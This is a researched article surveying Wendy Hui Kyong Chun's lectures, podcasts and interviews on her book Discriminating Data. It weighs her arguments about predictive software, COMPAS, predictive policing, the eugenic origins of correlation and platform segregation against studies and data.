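# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's public talks and interviews on data, discrimination and AI

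## Who Chun is, what the book argues and where Chun has spoken about it

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun is a media theorist at Simon Fraser University in Canada who wrote *Discriminating Data: Correlation, Neighborhoods, and the New Politics of Recognition* (MIT Press, 2021). The book is about predictive software, such as programs that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, choose which posts a person sees or match a face to a name. Chun argues that the methods themselves are built on the assumption that society is divided, and then help to keep it divided, whereas many critics blame the discrimination in such programs on bad data. Since 2021 she has made this case in lectures, podcasts and interviews. In 2025 and 2026 she turned to language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next) and to the technology industry's links with present-day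 fascism.

Chun and Koh (2013), in *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun in Conversation with Adeline Koh*, discussed Chun's double major in systems design engineering and English. Chun earned the engineering degree at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, and a doctorate in English literature at Princeton, according to Gustavus Adolphus College's speaker page, *Wendy Chun*. She then spent almost two decades at Brown University, where she chaired the Department of Modern Culture and Media and published three earlier books on digital media. When Moya Bailey, the host of the podcast Digital Alchemy, asked about the turn to the humanities, Chun recalled December 1989, when a gunman murdered women in an engineering classroom in Montreal. Chun was then an undergraduate at Waterloo and found that she had no tools for addressing the discrimination around her.

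In 2018 Chun moved to Simon Fraser as the Canada 150 Research Chair in New Media. In *Uncovering the Humanities in Data Science*, a 2021 podcast from Brown University's Cogut Institute for the Humanities, she said Canada had created the post to attract professors from the United States, Britain and elsewhere after 2016. At Simon Fraser she founded the Digital Democracies Institute, where humanities scholars and computer scientists work together on misinformation, polarization, abusive language and discriminatory algorithms. In one project, the institute works with Kalina Bontcheva's language-processing group at Sheffield on cases where it is impossible to tell whether a message is abusive from its wording alone. Chun said automatic detectors regularly flag Black English as abuse and censor people who are talking about racism.

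### The book in outline

The arguments depend on a few terms from machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. These examples, called *training data*, are past cases with known outcomes, such as the files of defendants whom a court released, with a note of whether the police later rearrested each one. Developers keep some past records out of training and use this *held-out data* to test the program by comparing its predictions with the known outcomes. A *proxy* is a recorded trait that stands in for an unrecorded one, as a postal code can stand in for race where people of different races live in different districts. A *recommender system*, such as those behind music playlists and social media feeds, chooses what to show a user based on the behavior of that user and similar users.

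Chun named the book's four concepts in *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun on Facebook ‘Friendship’ and Predicting the Future* (2022), an episode of The Good Robot, a feminist podcast about technology. Correlation measures how far two quantities vary together. Chun argues that eugenicists developed it to find traits that would persist, and that predictions built on it therefore carry forward whatever stayed the same in the past. Homophily is people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves. Chun argues that social networks treat it as an axiom and so make segregation their default. Authenticity, as Chun uses the term, is the demand to reveal a "true self", which also makes a person easier to predict. Recognition covers programs that identify people or sort them into types. Chun argues that such a program recognizes only what its makers have already told apart.

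Her example for recognition was discriminant analysis, the statistician Ronald Fisher's method of finding the measurements that best separate two groups. The analyst must start with the two groups. This also applies to any program that learns from labeled examples, but less directly to clustering programs, which look for groups without labels.

Chun gave a longer outline in the President's Faculty Lecture at Simon Fraser on 28 September 2021. Kayla Hilstob, a doctoral student in communication, summarized the lecture in Simon Fraser University's *Discriminating Data* (2021). By Hilstob's account, which is not a transcript, Chun said that the book has five aims:

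1. To expose how ignoring difference amplifies discrimination, today and historically. A program without race among its inputs can still pick it up through proxies.
2. To question the default assumptions beneath algorithms and data structures, chiefly those behind correlation and homophily.
3. To grasp what kind of future machine learning puts in place, by asking when, why and how its predictions work.
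4. To use existing AI systems to diagnose inequality, reading a biased program as evidence about the institutions behind its data.
5. To devise different algorithms, and different ways of verifying them, that would displace the eugenic and segregationist structures of present networks.

The second aim is about history and the third is about how working systems behave, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

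Chun had already gone through most of this list on the Brown podcast, as a "five-step program". In the transcript, the first step is to expose "how difference amplifies discrimination", which lacks the word "ignoring" and so means nearly the opposite of what Hilstob reported. Hilstob's version must be right, because Chun immediately criticized the "hopeful ignorance" of supposing that a program cannot be racist if race is not one of its factors. For the fourth step, Chun suggested keeping Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which marked down women's applications, as documentation of how Amazon had hired. The conversation moved on before she reached the fifth step, so Hilstob's summary is the better source for the plan to build alternatives.

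### Where Chun has spoken

One reader, in a review also titled *Discriminating Data*, would not recommend the book as an introduction to critical writing on technology, because it covers a wide range of topics in detail. The talks are an easier introduction. Chun recorded the Brown podcast while the book was in copyedits, and four public lectures followed within four weeks. The first was at Simon Fraser. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Nobel Conference Explores Challenges and Opportunities of Big Data* (2021) announced the next two, at the Westminster Town Hall Forum, a Minneapolis lecture series, on 4 October 2021 and at the college's Nobel Conference in Minnesota on 5 and 6 October. The fourth was at an arts festival on 23 October. The college's speaker page called the book "just-published", but Gray Area Festival's *Discriminating Data* (2021) gave its release date as 2 November, after all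 four lectures.

At the Nobel Conference, Chun spoke alongside people who build predictive models. Rhema Vaithianathan's models help social workers screen children at risk of abuse. The mathematician Talithia Williams told the conference that models need to include race and gender and to predict equitably, which is close to Chun's first aim. Gustavus Adolphus College's *RECAP* (2021) quotes only a few sentences from Chun, including her claim that learning programs "also determine the future", and the quotes do not show how she answered the other speakers. The college archived the video.

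The festival's abstract for the Gray Area talk repeats the Simon Fraser abstract almost word for word. Its central phrase, that polarization is a goal and not an error, reappears in many notices over the following year. Texts like these show what the organizers promised but give little idea of what a particular audience heard.

After the book came out, universities invited Chun to discuss it with other scholars. UConn Humanities Institute's *DHMS* (2021) announced a conversation with Yohei Igarashi for 18 November. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *“Discriminating Data” Book Discussion with Wendy Hui Kyong Chun* (2021) records one on 30 November with Sonja Solomun, a researcher on media and technology policy. Annenberg School for Communication's *Book Talk* (2022) announced another for 19 January 2022 with Sarah Banet-Weiser, whose work on authenticity Chun draws on. Two later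 conversations are on video, one with Nishant Shah in Vienna in October 2022, in University of Applied Arts Vienna's *The Rage of Data* (2022), and one with the artist Hito Steyerl, in ICI Berlin's *Discriminating Data*.

Chun's own words are easiest to check in the four podcast episodes with full transcripts: the Brown episode, *The Good Robot* (8 March 2022), an episode for the museum project Seeing Truth (20 October 2022) and ICA Productions' *Digital Alchemy* (31 January 2023). *Polarization as the Technological Goal* (Chun and Solomun, 2023) is a text interview with more on Canada and policy than the podcasts contain. The interviewers in all five are sympathetic academics, and none presses an objection.

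Chun has given few press interviews. *Being Watched*, a podcast from the news outlet The Conversation, features Chun and the technology policy researcher Yuan Stevens on surveillance and racist policing. The New Inquiry's *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun* lists a magazine interview dated 12 May 2020, a year and a half before the book. Almost none of the interviews are with newspapers or broadcasters, so Chun has rarely faced a skeptical reporter asking for a number or a counterexample.

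Most of the recent lectures share one title, "Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory". Chun gave a version at a Danish AI research centre on 19 June 2025, according to Pioneer Centre for AI's *LLMs and the Returns of Critical Theory* (2025). Others followed in Richmond, Virginia, on 23 October, listed in VCU's *Humanities and AI* (2025), and in Cambridge on 11 March 2026, listed in Cambridge Digital Humanities' *Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory* (2026). The Berlin keynote of 12 September 2025 had a different subject, described in an abstract in HKW's *Technofascism* (2025). Abstracts are the main evidence for the other lectures too. The Lüneburg lecture of 7 July 2026 has an abstract, in Leuphana University Lüneburg's *Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory* (2026), and a news report, Leuphana University Lüneburg's *Large Language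 Models in Focus* (2026). The report mostly rewords the abstract and quotes nothing Chun said that night.

### Engineers, feminists and a museum

On 10 February 2022 Chun gave an online talk at the University of Waterloo, where she had trained as an engineer. The university's *Critical Tech Talk 2* (2022) lists two respondents, including Queenie Wu, a fourth-year student in systems design engineering. About 400 people attended, according to *How to build more trust into data technology*, an article by Communitech, one of the sponsors. Chun told them that adding the humanities to engineering would not be enough, because unethical technology already contains bad social science and humanities, and she gave homophily as the example.

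During the evening, someone asked what a student intern should do about something that seems wrong. Chun recalled a work placement at an Ottawa modem maker, where a colleague used a misogynistic mnemonic to teach modem assembly. She had said nothing at the time. She said new hires should "never ignore it", even if they need time or a mentor before they act.

Communitech's article is a useful record of the event but imprecise about the book. It gives the subtitle as "Neighbourhoods, Individuals and Proxies", which is the name of a research stream at Chun's institute. It also describes homophily as promoting eugenics in the early twentieth century, whereas in the transcripts Chun connects eugenics with correlation and traces homophily to research on a housing project after the Second World War. The article's glossary defines homophily as a tendency of connected people to share characteristics,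 a pattern that could have several causes. Chun disputes the stronger belief that similarity produces the connection.

*Event Recap*, a later account of the same evening by the engineering student Arya Dixit, departs further from Chun's argument. Dixit took away the more familiar point that algorithms can reflect the biases of the people who design them, and added examples from traffic planning and résumé screening. The recap never discusses correlation, homophily or eugenics. Chun's claim is about the axioms of the methods, which even a designer free of prejudice would inherit.

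The Good Robot's hosts, Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth, asked what feminism contributes to thinking about technology. Chun answered that it exposes the limits of systems that only appear equal. The episode is also among the most technical of the transcripts. Chun described neural networks as layers of logistic regression, a statistical method for choosing between two outcomes, and explained how developers validate a model on data held back from training. The description of neural networks is a simplification, since many use units that do not work like logistic regression, and many choose among thousands of outcomes. The reports from Waterloo contain nothing so detailed, but the journalist and the student who wrote them may have left out similar explanations.

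In her conversation with the museum project, Chun used little of the book's vocabulary, mentioning homophily once and never correlation. Alexis Boylan of the UConn Humanities Institute opened by asking whether Chun believes in truth, and the conversation stayed on truth, archives and exhibits. Chun drew on the theorist Ariella Azoulay, who treats the people in an archive as companions whose worlds continue rather than as sources about a finished past. Her main example was Canada's residential schools for Indigenous children, where researchers studied malnourished pupils instead of feeding them better. She said this research became key to Canada's official food guide.

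Chun discussed climate models on both podcasts. On The Good Robot, she described them as predictions that people make in order to prevent the outcome, and said she wished developers would use machine learning in the same way. On Boylan's podcast, she used them to explain the difference between true and correct, saying that a climate model may get details of the atmosphere wrong and still be true.

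## Why Chun says predictive systems repeat a discriminatory past

Chun's main argument against predictive software is about how developers test it, and she explained it most fully on The Good Robot. She said that a model's accuracy figure comes from held-out data or another set of old records, and so measures the ability to "predict the past, not the future". A buyer who hears that a model is 90 percent accurate may mistake the figure for a record of successful forecasts. Critics often warn that a model trained on sexist decisions will make sexist predictions. Chun added that a test based on similarly discriminatory records will count those predictions as correct and fairer ones as mistakes. People then act on the sexist predictions and carry the old pattern into the next set of records.

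Suppose that 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply to a firm, which hires 40 of the men and 20 of the women. Measured against the firm's decisions, a model that copies all of them is 100 percent accurate. A model that selects 30 men and 30 women must reject at least 10 men whom the firm hired and select at least 10 women whom the firm rejected. It therefore differs from the firm in at least 20 of 200 cases and can be at most 90 percent accurate. A developer who chooses by accuracy will choose the copy, even if they have no wish to favor men.

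Chun used credit as an example of the last step in *Reimagining Networks*, a 2020 interview in The New Inquiry. A lender that refuses an applicant because of how similar people behaved changes what the applicant can do next. The lender also never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so it can't tell from its records whether the refusal was a mistake.

Chun's premise about past data describes how models are ordinarily developed, but developers can also record a model's predictions, wait, and compare them with later events. Those events are also in the past by the time anyone counts them, but forecasting only requires that the predictions come first.

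What the records measure matters more. "Hired" is the firm's own decision, and the example works because the test treats that decision as the right answer. If the firm instead tested its models on job performance, measured fairly, the women would do as well as the men and a model that favored men would lose accuracy. The firm would still not know how the 140 people it rejected would have performed. "Reoffended" is an outcome, but courts rarely observe it. They have arrest records, which depend on both what people do and where the police look. If officers catch twice as large a share of offenders in one district as in another, a model trained on arrests will rate the first district's residents as riskier. Later arrests will appear to confirm that rating, so testing on future data does not remove the error.

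Face recognition has a related problem, because the faces used to test a program can be as unrepresentative as those used to train it. In the Simon Fraser lecture, according to Hilstob's summary, Chun said that the training images show mostly white US celebrities, and asked the audience to imagine a world unable to change from this "deepfake past". *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, measured the effect in commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. One standard set of test faces was about 80 percent lighter-skinned. On such a set, a program that correctly classifies 99 percent of lighter-skinned faces and 70 percent of darker-skinned ones still scores 93 percent overall. Buolamwini and Gebru built a balanced set, and within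 about a year the three companies they had tested substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Better test data can therefore correct this kind of failure.

Chun doubts that the correction goes far enough. In the book's introduction, *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time* (2021), Chun argues that better recognition of Black faces will not end discriminatory policing, because the police already over-recognize some minorities. The introduction cites a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's Rekognition program wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police photographs. People of color made up 39 percent of the false matches but only 20 percent of Congress. Amazon objected that the testers had used a lower confidence setting than it recommended for police work.

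### COMPAS and ignoring race

Chun's usual courtroom example is COMPAS, a commercial program that gives defendants a risk score. Hilstob quotes her explanation of its bias: if "a program can't see race, it can't see racism". Two defendants may each have three earlier arrests, one from a district where the police stop people constantly and the other from a district they seldom patrol. The arrests are weaker evidence about the first defendant's conduct, but a program with no information about race or policing treats the two records alike. Other inputs also act as proxies for race. In her introduction, Chun points to schooling, employment, the criminal histories of friends and family, and whether the screener suspects gang membership.

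Communitech's report of the Waterloo talk wrongly listed race among the predictors that critics had faulted COMPAS for using. The program's 137 questions do not include one about race, and Chun's argument depends on that omission.

Chun mistakenly said on the Cogut Institute for the Humanities podcast that programs like COMPAS "were actually launched during the Obama administration" to counter racism. The company Northpointe developed COMPAS in 1998, and New York State began a pilot with people on probation in 2001, eight years before Obama took office. The use of such programs did spread during his presidency, and some reformers hoped that their scores would be fairer than judges' hunches. But Obama's attorney general, Eric Holder, warned in 2014 that such scores might worsen unequal treatment in the courts.

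The evidence that COMPAS discriminates comes mainly from *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Chun's account of validation leaves out this kind of test, which compares predictions with what happened later.

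| ProPublica's Broward County data | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not charged again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated lower risk, among those charged again | 28% | 48% |
| Charged again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the middle two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied by pointing to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating means nearly the same thing for both groups.

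Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), showed why both could be right. Let *p* be the share of a group who are charged again, *V* the share of its higher-risk ratings that prove correct, and *M* the share of its reoffenders whom the program misses. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk rating, must then equal

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*).

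If *V* is 60 percent and *M* is 35 percent in both groups, the false alarm rate is 43 percent in a group where *p* is 50 percent and 29 percent in a group where *p* is 40 percent. No adjustment to an imperfect program can make all three measures equal across the groups while their rates of new charges differ. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

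The proofs take the recorded rates as given, so they don't address Chun's complaint, which is about how those rates arose. If the gap between 51 and 39 percent comes partly from heavier policing of Black districts, then the last row, which Northpointe relied on, partly measures policing.

Some data scientists disputed ProPublica's analysis, arguing that age and faulty data explain more of the scores than proxies for race do. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid later found, in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), that a simple formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions was as accurate as COMPAS, with similar racial disparities. Chun replies in her introduction that where policing is uneven, age at first arrest and faulty data are "arguably proxies for racism, if not race". That is plausible for age at first arrest, which depends on when the police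 first intervene, but less so for current age, because people of every race offend less as they grow older.

### Police software

A court's risk score concerns one person the police have already arrested, while predictive policing guides the police before an arrest. In *Algorithmic paranoia*, Sheehey (2018) divides predictive policing programs into those that pick out places, such as PredPol in Los Angeles, and those that pick out people, such as Chicago's Strategic Subject List.

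Chun seems to have spoken about such programs much less than about COMPAS. Neither the published summaries of her autumn 2021 Simon Fraser and Nobel Conference lectures nor the transcripts of the Brown and Good Robot podcasts mention them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy mentioned predictive policing in its notice for the November 2021 discussion, but those are the organizer's words, not Chun's. She did discuss racist policing more generally on The Conversation's podcast. She discusses such programs in detail in the book.

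There she focuses on the Chicago list. According to the introduction, the police wanted to identify the 420 people most likely to kill or be killed, and to visit those at the top. If someone had been arrested with a person who later became a gun victim, officers counted that as a close tie, however old the arrest. Race did not have to be an input, because Chicago is so segregated that a person's associates largely reveal their race. The sociologist Andrew Papachristos's research on homicide in two mostly Black communities inspired the list, although he had no part in making it, according to Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?*.

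The list did not reduce killings. mathbabe's *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016) quotes an evaluation by RAND Corporation researchers, which found that homicides were already falling before the list began and fell no faster afterward. People on the list were no safer than similar people who were not on it, but they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This fits Chun's claim that predictions help produce their own confirmation, since officers with a list of suspects may investigate those people first. The higher arrest rate could also partly reflect good detection, and arrests alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

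Robert McDaniel's case is closer to a prediction that came true because the police acted on it. McDaniel, whose only conviction was for a misdemeanor, told reporters that a police visit would make neighbors think he was an informer. The Verge reported in 2021 that he had since been shot twice and that he blamed the police attention.

The list began with a few hundred names, but Upturn later found almost 400,000 people on it. About 290,000 of them had scores that the police said would bring more scrutiny, and age was the most important factor in the score. The police have since abandoned the list, according to Just Tech's *CPD Decommissions ‘Strategic Subject List’*.

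Programs that predict where crimes will happen also depend on what their records measure. Some use arrests, and others use crimes reported by the public, which depend less on where officers patrol. But WHYY's *How does A.I. technology exacerbate inequalities in policing?* notes that callers also report Black people who are doing nothing criminal. The largest analysis, which Hickey introduces in *Surya Mattu and Aaron Sankin on the perils of crime prediction algorithms*, is by the news outlet The Markup. It covered 5.9 million PredPol predictions from 2018 to 2021 and found persistent racial bias in where the program sent patrols.

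Evidence that patrols then feed back into the data is more mixed. *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, simulated PredPol's published method on drug arrests in Oakland. The method would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler, reported a field experiment in Los Angeles. It found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when officers followed the program and days when they followed human analysts. Two of the three researchers had founded PredPol, and their comparison does not show whether the analysts' own choices were biased.

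PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Truthout's *Predictive Police Tech Isn’t Making Communities Safer* judges that both kinds of program have largely failed, but governments have not given up on them. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban does not cover most place-based programs. In Britain, Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that 32 police forces had used place-based prediction and 11 had used programs that assess individuals. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for a crime-predicting map of England and Wales by 2030, and in January 2026 it promised £115 million over three years for a national police AI centre.

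### Correlation and eugenics

Chun traces the assumption that the future will resemble the past to the eugenicists who developed correlation. On The Good Robot, she also credited them with component analysis and with linear and logistic regression. The book's wording, as Galloway quotes it in his review *Big Bro*, is narrower: "British eugenicists developed correlation and linear regression".

Much of this history is accurate. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 and published a way to measure "co-relation" in 1888, using measurements of human bodies. Karl Pearson, who later became London's first professor of eugenics, put the correlation formula into its modern form in 1896 and described principal components in 1901. Ronald Fisher published discriminant analysis in the *Annals of Eugenics* in 1936, although his worked example used iris flowers.

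The mathematics also has other origins. In 1805, Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares, the usual method of fitting a line in linear regression, as a way to calculate comets' orbits. Logistic regression does not belong on Chun's list, because its curve comes from Pierre-François Verhulst's work on population growth in the 1830s and 1840s, and Joseph Berkson developed the method in 1944 to analyze responses to doses of drugs and poisons.

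Chun also said that Pearson thought learning impossible. In 1903, Pearson actually argued that no scheme of education could raise hereditary weakness to the level of hereditary strength, which is a claim about the limits of schooling. It still supports Chun's view that he looked for traits that would not change.

A critic can accept all of this and still object that a method's origin does not determine how it is used. For example, Pearson's colleague Udny Yule was applying regression to poor relief by the 1890s. But the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981) that Pearson's interest in heredity influenced which measures of association he preferred, so the politics may have affected some of the mathematics.

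An analyst who uses a correlation coefficient to predict must assume that the relationship will hold in new cases. That assumption is not in the formula, which multiplies each case's distance from the average on one quantity by its distance on the other, adds up the products and rescales the total to lie between −1 and +1. Predicting with decision trees, which did not originate in eugenics, requires the same assumption. Chun's worry about closing off the future therefore applies better to that assumption than to who invented the formula.

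Chun anticipated the objection. On The Good Robot, she denied claiming that everyone who uses statistics is a eugenicist, and blamed what the tools were made to find. In the introduction, she declines to condemn the tools as "inherently eugenicist" and discusses climatologists who use proxies and related mathematical methods to reconstruct past temperatures. That example supports the objection as much as it supports Chun, because in climatology the same tools help people change the future.

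Chun extends the argument by describing neural networks as layers of logistic regression, with a choice between A and B at every level. The arithmetic is right for one older type of unit, which takes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs 1/(1 + e^−*z*), as logistic regression does. But logistic regression learns from cases already labeled A or B, and the units in a network's inner layers have no such labels. They pass numbers to the next layer, and training adjusts all the units together. Stacking layers also lets the program represent patterns that a single logistic regression can't. With two inputs, for example, a two-layer network can pick out the cases where exactly one of two conditions holds. Chun's description fits best at the last layer of a program that sorts people into two groups, where the labels do apply.

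### Biased models as evidence and warning

Chun told the Nobel Conference audience to ask how to use models "and the flaws of them, in order to imagine a better future", as quoted by Gustavus Adolphus College. She does not want to throw biased models away. With the AI researcher Kate Crawford, she leads a working group called Machine Unlearning, which asks what machine learning would be like if it drew on fuller ideas of learning, including criticism of the idea that learning is steady progress. Computer scientists use the same phrase to mean removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model.

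Chun's favorite candidate for reuse is Amazon's abandoned hiring tool. On the Cogut Institute for the Humanities podcast, she said that "almost every hiring decision Amazon made" had gone into it, that résumés lost points for the word "woman", and that they were rumored to gain points for "Chad". The original report, by Jeffrey Dastin for Reuters in October 2018, supports only part of this. Amazon's engineers trained the models on résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés containing "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Reuters did not mention Chad. A similar story in Quartz that month was about the name Jared and another company's tool.

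For Chun's proposal, a model trained on hiring decisions could document how Amazon treated men and women with similar qualifications, but one trained on the résumés Amazon received may partly document who applied. Dastin also reported that the tool often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, so its recommendations are poor evidence of either. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, although Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. An investigator would learn more from the applications and decisions themselves. A model could help find patterns in them, which the investigator would then have to check against comparable applicants.

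Chun applies the same reasoning to COMPAS. In The New Inquiry she called its bias historical evidence about the penal system. She compared the right response to climate science, where people try to fix the world rather than the model when a model predicts catastrophe. On The Good Robot she went further and said that the model has failed if its predictions can be validated.

But climate scientists do validate their models by running them on past conditions. Their projections also depend on emissions, so a projection for high emissions can be sound even if emissions fall. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later temperatures. Fourteen were consistent with the record once the researchers allowed for the actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. Climate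 models can project the effects of different emissions because they represent physical causes. A model trained only to find résumés that resemble earlier ones cannot show what would happen if the firm changed its interviews or advertised elsewhere.

People also have to decide how to respond to a warning. Chicago's police made their list to prevent the shootings it predicted, which is formally what Chun asks for, but they responded by visiting the people on it. Chun would direct the response at the institution that produced the records. For Amazon, that would mean examining how it hires, and for COMPAS, examining how the police and courts treat the people whose histories the program scores.

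## Why Chun says platforms segregate their users

Chun's argument about social media, like her argument about risk scores, starts with a program that uses other people's records to fill gaps in its data about one person. She explained the steps in the 2023 interview with Sonja Solomun, after saying that polarization is "a technical goal not an error". According to Chun and Solomun, a platform tries to show each user posts and advertisements that the user will respond to. It has too little data on any one user to do this well, so it also uses data from users whose behavior looks similar. Chun calls this group the user's network neighborhood. The platform looks for the proxies that sort people into such groups most efficiently, and the groups often follow race, gender or sexuality.

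Suppose a listener has liked three songs. The platform finds the 500 users whose likes overlap most with those three, finds that 300 of them like a fourth song, and recommends it. The calculation doesn't use ethnicity, but if musical taste differs by ethnicity, most of the 500 may share the listener's ethnicity, and the fourth song will then help determine the next 500. On the Cogut Institute for the Humanities podcast, Chun said that unusual tastes are the useful ones. Liking Harry Potter distinguishes a person from hardly anyone, but liking the film *Napoleon Dynamite* puts them in a different category.

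Chun told Solomun that a fan of the rap group Wu-Tang Clan is "allegedly" a straight man. The example matches a finding by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel in *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), which used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. Given one Black and one white user, their model correctly identified which was which 95 percent of the time. For a gay and a straight man, the figure was 88 percent, although fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups. The model combined each person's many likes, and a single like is weak evidence.

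Chun's explanation supports reading "polarization is the goal" to mean that designers want to sort users and that polarization follows. The phrase could also mean that designers want users to hate each other, or only that sorting is one of several causes of polarization. Chun told Solomun that platforms look for "clusters of interest" to give people what they want, and she attributed no wish for hostility to anyone. At Waterloo, according to Communitech, she called angry clusters a consequence of recommender systems. On The Good Robot, she called echo chambers the goal, which fits her explanation better than "polarization" does.

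Chun has offered two explanations for why users become angry, since sorting people does not by itself make them so. The first is that networks gather similar people into "agitated clusters of comforting rage", held together by hatred of something outside. In *The Space between Us*, Chun compares them to iron filings, which repel one another at each pole of a magnet but stay there because the opposite pole attracts them. The second, from the Cogut podcast, is that sites that earn by the click profit from outrageous material, whether or not they show it to like-minded people.

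Chun also told Solomun that Facebook became more toxic when it changed the feed to "just your friends and family", citing Frances Haugen's testimony. Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in October 2021. The 2018 change she described kept news, pages and groups in the feed but ranked posts by the comments, reshares and reactions they were likely to attract, with extra weight for exchanges between friends and family. Haugen blamed ranking by engagement and recommended ordering posts mainly by time, so her testimony supports Chun's point about clicks more than the one about similarity.

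### Friendship and authenticity

On The Good Robot, Chun said that social networks had forced friendship to be mutual. She recalled sending valentines at school without knowing whether the other child would send one back. Platforms insist on mutual friendship, she said, because it makes mathematics and prediction easier. Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 possible mutual ties but 999,000 possible one-way ties, and a mutual tie gives the platform evidence about both people.

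Real friendships are often one-sided. In *Are You Your Friends' Friend?* (2016), Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues asked 84 students to rate one another. The students expected 94 percent of their friendships to be mutual, but only 53 percent were. Chun's account fits Facebook's friend requests better than X or Instagram, where people can follow someone who does not follow them back. Those platforms also make recommendations, so mutual friendship is convenient for platforms but not necessary. In The New Inquiry, Chun added that a "friends only" setting encourages people to reveal more than they would in public, while the company still records everything.

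Chun thinks the demand for authenticity makes people more predictable, and it also encourages them to reveal more. On the Cogut podcast, she gave the example of workplaces that ask people to share a secret or come in wearing pajamas. In The New Inquiry, however, she said that users carefully craft their online selves, as actors play characters. Both can be true, because a recommender system relies on consistent behavior, whether or not it is sincere. It will show more opera to someone who keeps clicking on it, even if that person is only pretending to love it.

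Authenticity is also central to Chun's approach to misinformation. Her institute studies when people find a story true, whether or not it is correct, and she told the Cogut podcast that the more some politicians lie, the more authentic they appear. In *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (2018), Oliver Hahl, Minjae Kim and Ezra Zuckerman Sivan found such an effect when the people in their experiments belonged to a group that had reason to see the political establishment as illegitimate. Those people accepted a lying candidate as authentic.

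Chun's evidence on corrections is weaker. In The New Inquiry she said the political scientist Brendan Nyhan had shown that correcting opponents of vaccines can entrench their views. Nyhan and colleagues reported in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014) that refuting the supposed link with autism made the most hostile parents less willing to vaccinate, even though it reduced belief in the link. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), and found no reliable case of people moving further from the facts. With Solomun, Chun argued instead that corrections arrive late, often reach a different audience, and can revive interest in a debunked story. Wood and Porter's finding does not contradict these objections.

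### Experiments on feeds

The largest tests of whether feeds polarize people came from a partnership between Meta and academic researchers during the 2020 US election. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* (2023), by Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues, used data on 208 million users and found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news. The separation was greater in the posts that appeared in users' feeds than in all the posts available from their friends, pages and groups, and it was greatest in the posts they engaged with. This supports Chun's claim that platforms sort their users.

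Two experiments then changed the sorting and found no detectable change in polarization. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users. After three months, those users disliked the opposing party as much as the others did, and their opinions were no less extreme. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and showed some of them posts in chronological order. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but were no less polarized.

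Three months may be too short to undo years of use, and the participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison was not with Facebook's usual algorithm.

More recent work on X suggests that the content of posts matters more than whether they come from like-minded people. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed some participants fewer of them and others more. On a 100-point scale, feelings toward the opposing party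 became about two points warmer among those who saw fewer of these posts and about two points colder among those who saw more. The researchers compared the size of these shifts to about three years of change nationwide.

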